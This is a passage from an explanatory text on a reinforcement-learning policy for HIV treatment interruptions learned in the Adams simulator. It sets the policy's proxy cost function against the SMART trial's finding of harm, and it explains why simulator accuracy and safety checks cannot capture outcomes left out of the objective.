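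The learning method, *fitted Q iteration*, uses the same target as Q-learning, but minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. It starts from the immediate cost of each treatment. It then calculates a new target for every record, fits 50 decision trees to these targets and averages their predictions, and repeats these steps 400 times. Each repetition extends the estimates five days further ahead. With a γ of 0.98, a cost one year away counts for about 23% of an immediate one.

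The learned policy switched the drugs on and off for about 380 days and then stopped both permanently. The simulated patient reached the healthy state, with more CD4 cells and less virus than under continuous treatment or no treatment.

### What the policy was paid for

Ernst and colleagues used nearly the same cost as Adams and colleagues:

$$c = 0.1\,V + 20{,}000\,\varepsilon_1^2 + 2{,}000\,\varepsilon_2^2 - 1{,}000\,E$$

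The formula subtracts points for virus and drugs and adds points for killer cells. In the healthy state, the virus subtracts about 42 points and both drugs together would subtract 9,980, while the killer cells add 353 million. Ten extra killer cells per millilitre are enough to offset the penalty for both drugs. The policy therefore scores well mainly by raising the number of killer cells, and its effects on virus and drug use are mostly by-products.

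This weighting can favour a stronger infection. If a patient in the healthy state took both drugs permanently, the equations would settle at about 302 copies of virus instead of 415, but with only 45,000 killer cells, because a weaker infection triggers fewer of them. The formula counts the drop in killer cells as a large loss. Killer cells help a patient by controlling the virus, but the formula rewards the cells themselves.

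Ernst and colleagues acknowledged that choosing a cost function for real patients would require medical expertise. They listed other obstacles, such as the lack of any way to count infected and healthy cells separately, and the differences between patients. All 300 of their simulated patients had identical parameters.

### How long real patients kept control

Adams and colleagues cited an early report in which five of eight patients kept the virus below 500 copies for five to nine months after stopping treatment. Kaufmann, Lichterfeld and colleagues (2004), in *Limited Durability of Viral Control following Treated Acute HIV Infection*, followed an enlarged group of 14 patients for longer. Eleven kept the virus below 5,000 copies for at least 90 days, but only three did so for more than two years. Further interruptions did not make control last longer. In the model, however, a patient who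 reaches the healthy state stays there.

Those 14 had started treatment soon after infection, which probably gave them a better chance than most. *Randomized, Controlled Trial of Therapy Interruption in Chronic HIV-1 Infection* tested repeated interruptions in 42 people with long-standing infection. When everyone then stopped treatment, the virus rebounded after a median of five weeks in those who had had earlier interruptions and four weeks in those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial used a fixed schedule of pauses rather than the learned policy, but its result counts against the idea that pauses train the immune system.

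The simulated drugs are also too weak. If a patient with few killer cells takes both drugs continuously, the Adams equations have a steady state at about 12,000 copies of virus per millilitre. Real combination therapy usually suppresses the virus to below 400. The learned policy therefore outperformed a simulated continuous treatment that is much less effective than the real treatment it would replace.

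A different model can also reverse the conclusion. Mancini, Castiglione and colleagues (2012), in *HIV Reservoirs and Immune Surveillance Evasion*, simulated the infection inside lymph nodes and found that structured interruptions would fail even if the virus never became resistant.

### The SMART trial

*CD4+ Count-Guided Interruption of Antiretroviral Treatment* (2006) reports the largest test of interruptions, a trial by the SMART Study Group with 5,472 participants in 33 countries. It appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* two weeks before Ernst and colleagues presented their paper. All participants had more than 350 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre (350,000 per millilitre). Half were to take their drugs continuously. The other half were to stop or postpone treatment until their count fell below 250, take the drugs until it rose above 350, and then stop again.

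The investigators expected interruptions to help. They designed the trial to detect a 17% reduction in AIDS-related illness or death, and thought less exposure to the drugs would lower the rate of cardiovascular disease by 15%. In January 2006, after an average follow-up of 16 months, the safety board recommended stopping enrolment because interruptions were causing harm.

| Outcome | Interrupted treatment | Continuous treatment | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
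|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic disease or death | 120 | 47 | 2.6 (1.9 to 3.7) |
| Death from any cause | 55 | 30 | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.9) |
| Major cardiovascular, kidney or liver disease | 65 | 39 | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.5) |

(A hazard ratio of 2 means that events occur at twice the rate. Opportunistic diseases are those that take advantage of a weak immune system.)

Opportunistic disease caused only four of the 55 deaths in the group with treatment interruptions and three of the 30 in the group without. The most common known causes were other cancers (11 deaths with interruptions and 5 without) and cardiovascular disease (7 and 4). These comparisons are uncertain because the investigators could not determine the cause of 15 deaths in the interruption group and three in the group without interruptions.

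The CD4 count and the amount of virus explained much of the extra risk. Adjusting for the latest values of both reduced the hazard ratio for opportunistic disease or death from 2.6 to 1.5. *Inferior Clinical Outcome of the CD4+ Cell Count-Guided Antiretroviral Treatment Interruption Strategy* (2008) reports that uncontrolled virus was associated with higher risk even while the CD4 count stayed above 350.

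Kuller, Tracy and colleagues (2008), in *Inflammatory and Coagulation Biomarkers and Mortality in Patients with HIV Infection*, looked for a mechanism in stored blood samples. One month after the trial began, interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation, had risen by 30% in the interruption group and not at all in the other. D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, had risen by 16% in the interruption group and 5% in the other. Participants with high levels of either marker when they entered the trial were much more likely to die during it. These associations suggest, but do not prove, that the returning virus promotes inflammation and clotting, which then raise the risk of death from causes other than AIDS.

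### A different rule for different patients

SMART could not refute the policy that Ernst and colleagues had learned, because it did not test that policy. The trial's rule used only the CD4 count and aimed to spare patients the drugs. The learned policy used all six quantities, could change treatment every five days and aimed to build up killer cells. The patients also differed. According to NIAID's *NEJM Article on the SMART Study* (2006), participants had taken HIV drugs for a median of six years, and most entered the trial with the virus under control. The simulated patients started with uncontrolled virus and about 164 healthy CD4 cells per cubic millimetre, a level at which SMART's rule would have required treatment.

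If the learned policy really brought people to the healthy state, with about 970 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre and 415 copies of virus, SMART would provide little evidence about their risk once they were there, because interruptions in the trial mostly left people with high viral loads.

The trial does matter for judging such a policy, because it found that stopping treatment can raise the risk of heart disease, cancer and death, and the Adams model includes none of these.

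### Wrong dynamics and missing outcomes

The two problems with this simulator require different evidence to find and different work to fix.

A simulator has *wrong dynamics* when it mispredicts a variable it includes. For example, it might predict lasting control of the virus when the virus actually returns after five weeks. Measurements of the virus can reveal this error. The model-error bound from the insulin example concerns errors of this kind.

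An *incomplete objective* leaves out something that matters to the patient. We can write the harm that a policy π really does as

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + L(\pi)$$

where *J* is the cost that the designers wrote down and *L* is the harm from everything they left out. A perfect simulator would calculate *J* exactly. It would predict every virus and cell count correctly, and its error bound would be zero, but it would still give no information about *L*. If stopping the drugs lowers *J* by 10 and raises *L* by 30, the program will choose to stop them, and better predictions of *J* will only make it more certain.

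To add the missing outcome to the objective, designers need to know how treatment affects it. Before SMART, the evidence suggested that the drugs raised cardiovascular risk, so a team that added heart disease to the objective in 2005 would probably have pushed the policy further toward interrupting treatment. The trial found the harm of interruption because it counted deaths from any cause, so nobody had to predict what people would die of.

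### Why the safeguards do not help

The training program uses simulated events to check whether a policy stays within a safety limit. Heart attacks never occur in this simulator, so every policy satisfies a limit on them. A designer could limit the amount of virus instead, which might protect the heart indirectly, but would first have to know that the virus affects the heart and choose a low enough limit.

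Shields have the same problem because they check only the quantities they measure or forecast. SMART's rule worked rather like a shield on the CD4 count, since it restarted treatment whenever the count fell below 250. The investigators chose that threshold because earlier studies had found a low risk of AIDS above 200. The rule limited the interruption group's time below 250 to 8.6% of follow-up, but the group still had more heart disease and more deaths than the group assigned to continuous treatment.

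If doctors in the records almost never stopped treatment, a policy trained with conservative learning would rarely stop it either, even if the records did not include their reasons. But Ernst and colleagues planned to learn from trials of interruptions, whose records would contain many pauses, so a conservative method would treat pauses as familiar. A penalty for uncertainty would not discourage them either, because several networks can make very similar predictions about the virus while none of them predicts heart disease.

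### From treatment proposal to benchmark

Researchers have since used the Adams model mainly to compare algorithms. It suits this because the virus and cell counts interact in complicated ways, the benefit of treatment arrives months later, and anyone can rerun the same simulated patient under another policy. *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies* (2012) uses it to test a planning method that starts from the unhealthy state. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) compares a new algorithm with Ernst and colleagues' algorithm. Published eight years after SMART, it describes structured interruption as a strategy that "has received a lot of attention recently".

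Some later work has corrected weaknesses in the original experiment. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2017) simulates patients who differ from one another and reports a method that learns a good policy for a new patient after a single course of treatment. Varied patients make the dynamics harder to exploit, but a policy still counts as good if it brings the patient to the model's healthy state.

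The reward has also remained narrow. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) tries to predict a policy's long-term value from its early results, which would be useful in a real trial. Its HIV experiment evaluates a policy designed to use fewer drugs. The experiment calculates long-term value from the virus and the HIV-specific immune cells over 200 steps, so even an accurate prediction would not reveal an increase in heart disease.

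*Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) uses the simulator to test forecasts of what would happen under alternative treatments. The simulated doctors choose drugs partly based on how ill the patient is, and the researchers can vary how strongly illness affects the choice. The simulator then gives the correct outcome for treatments the patient did not receive. This is a sound test of a forecasting method even if the Adams model does not describe HIV accurately.
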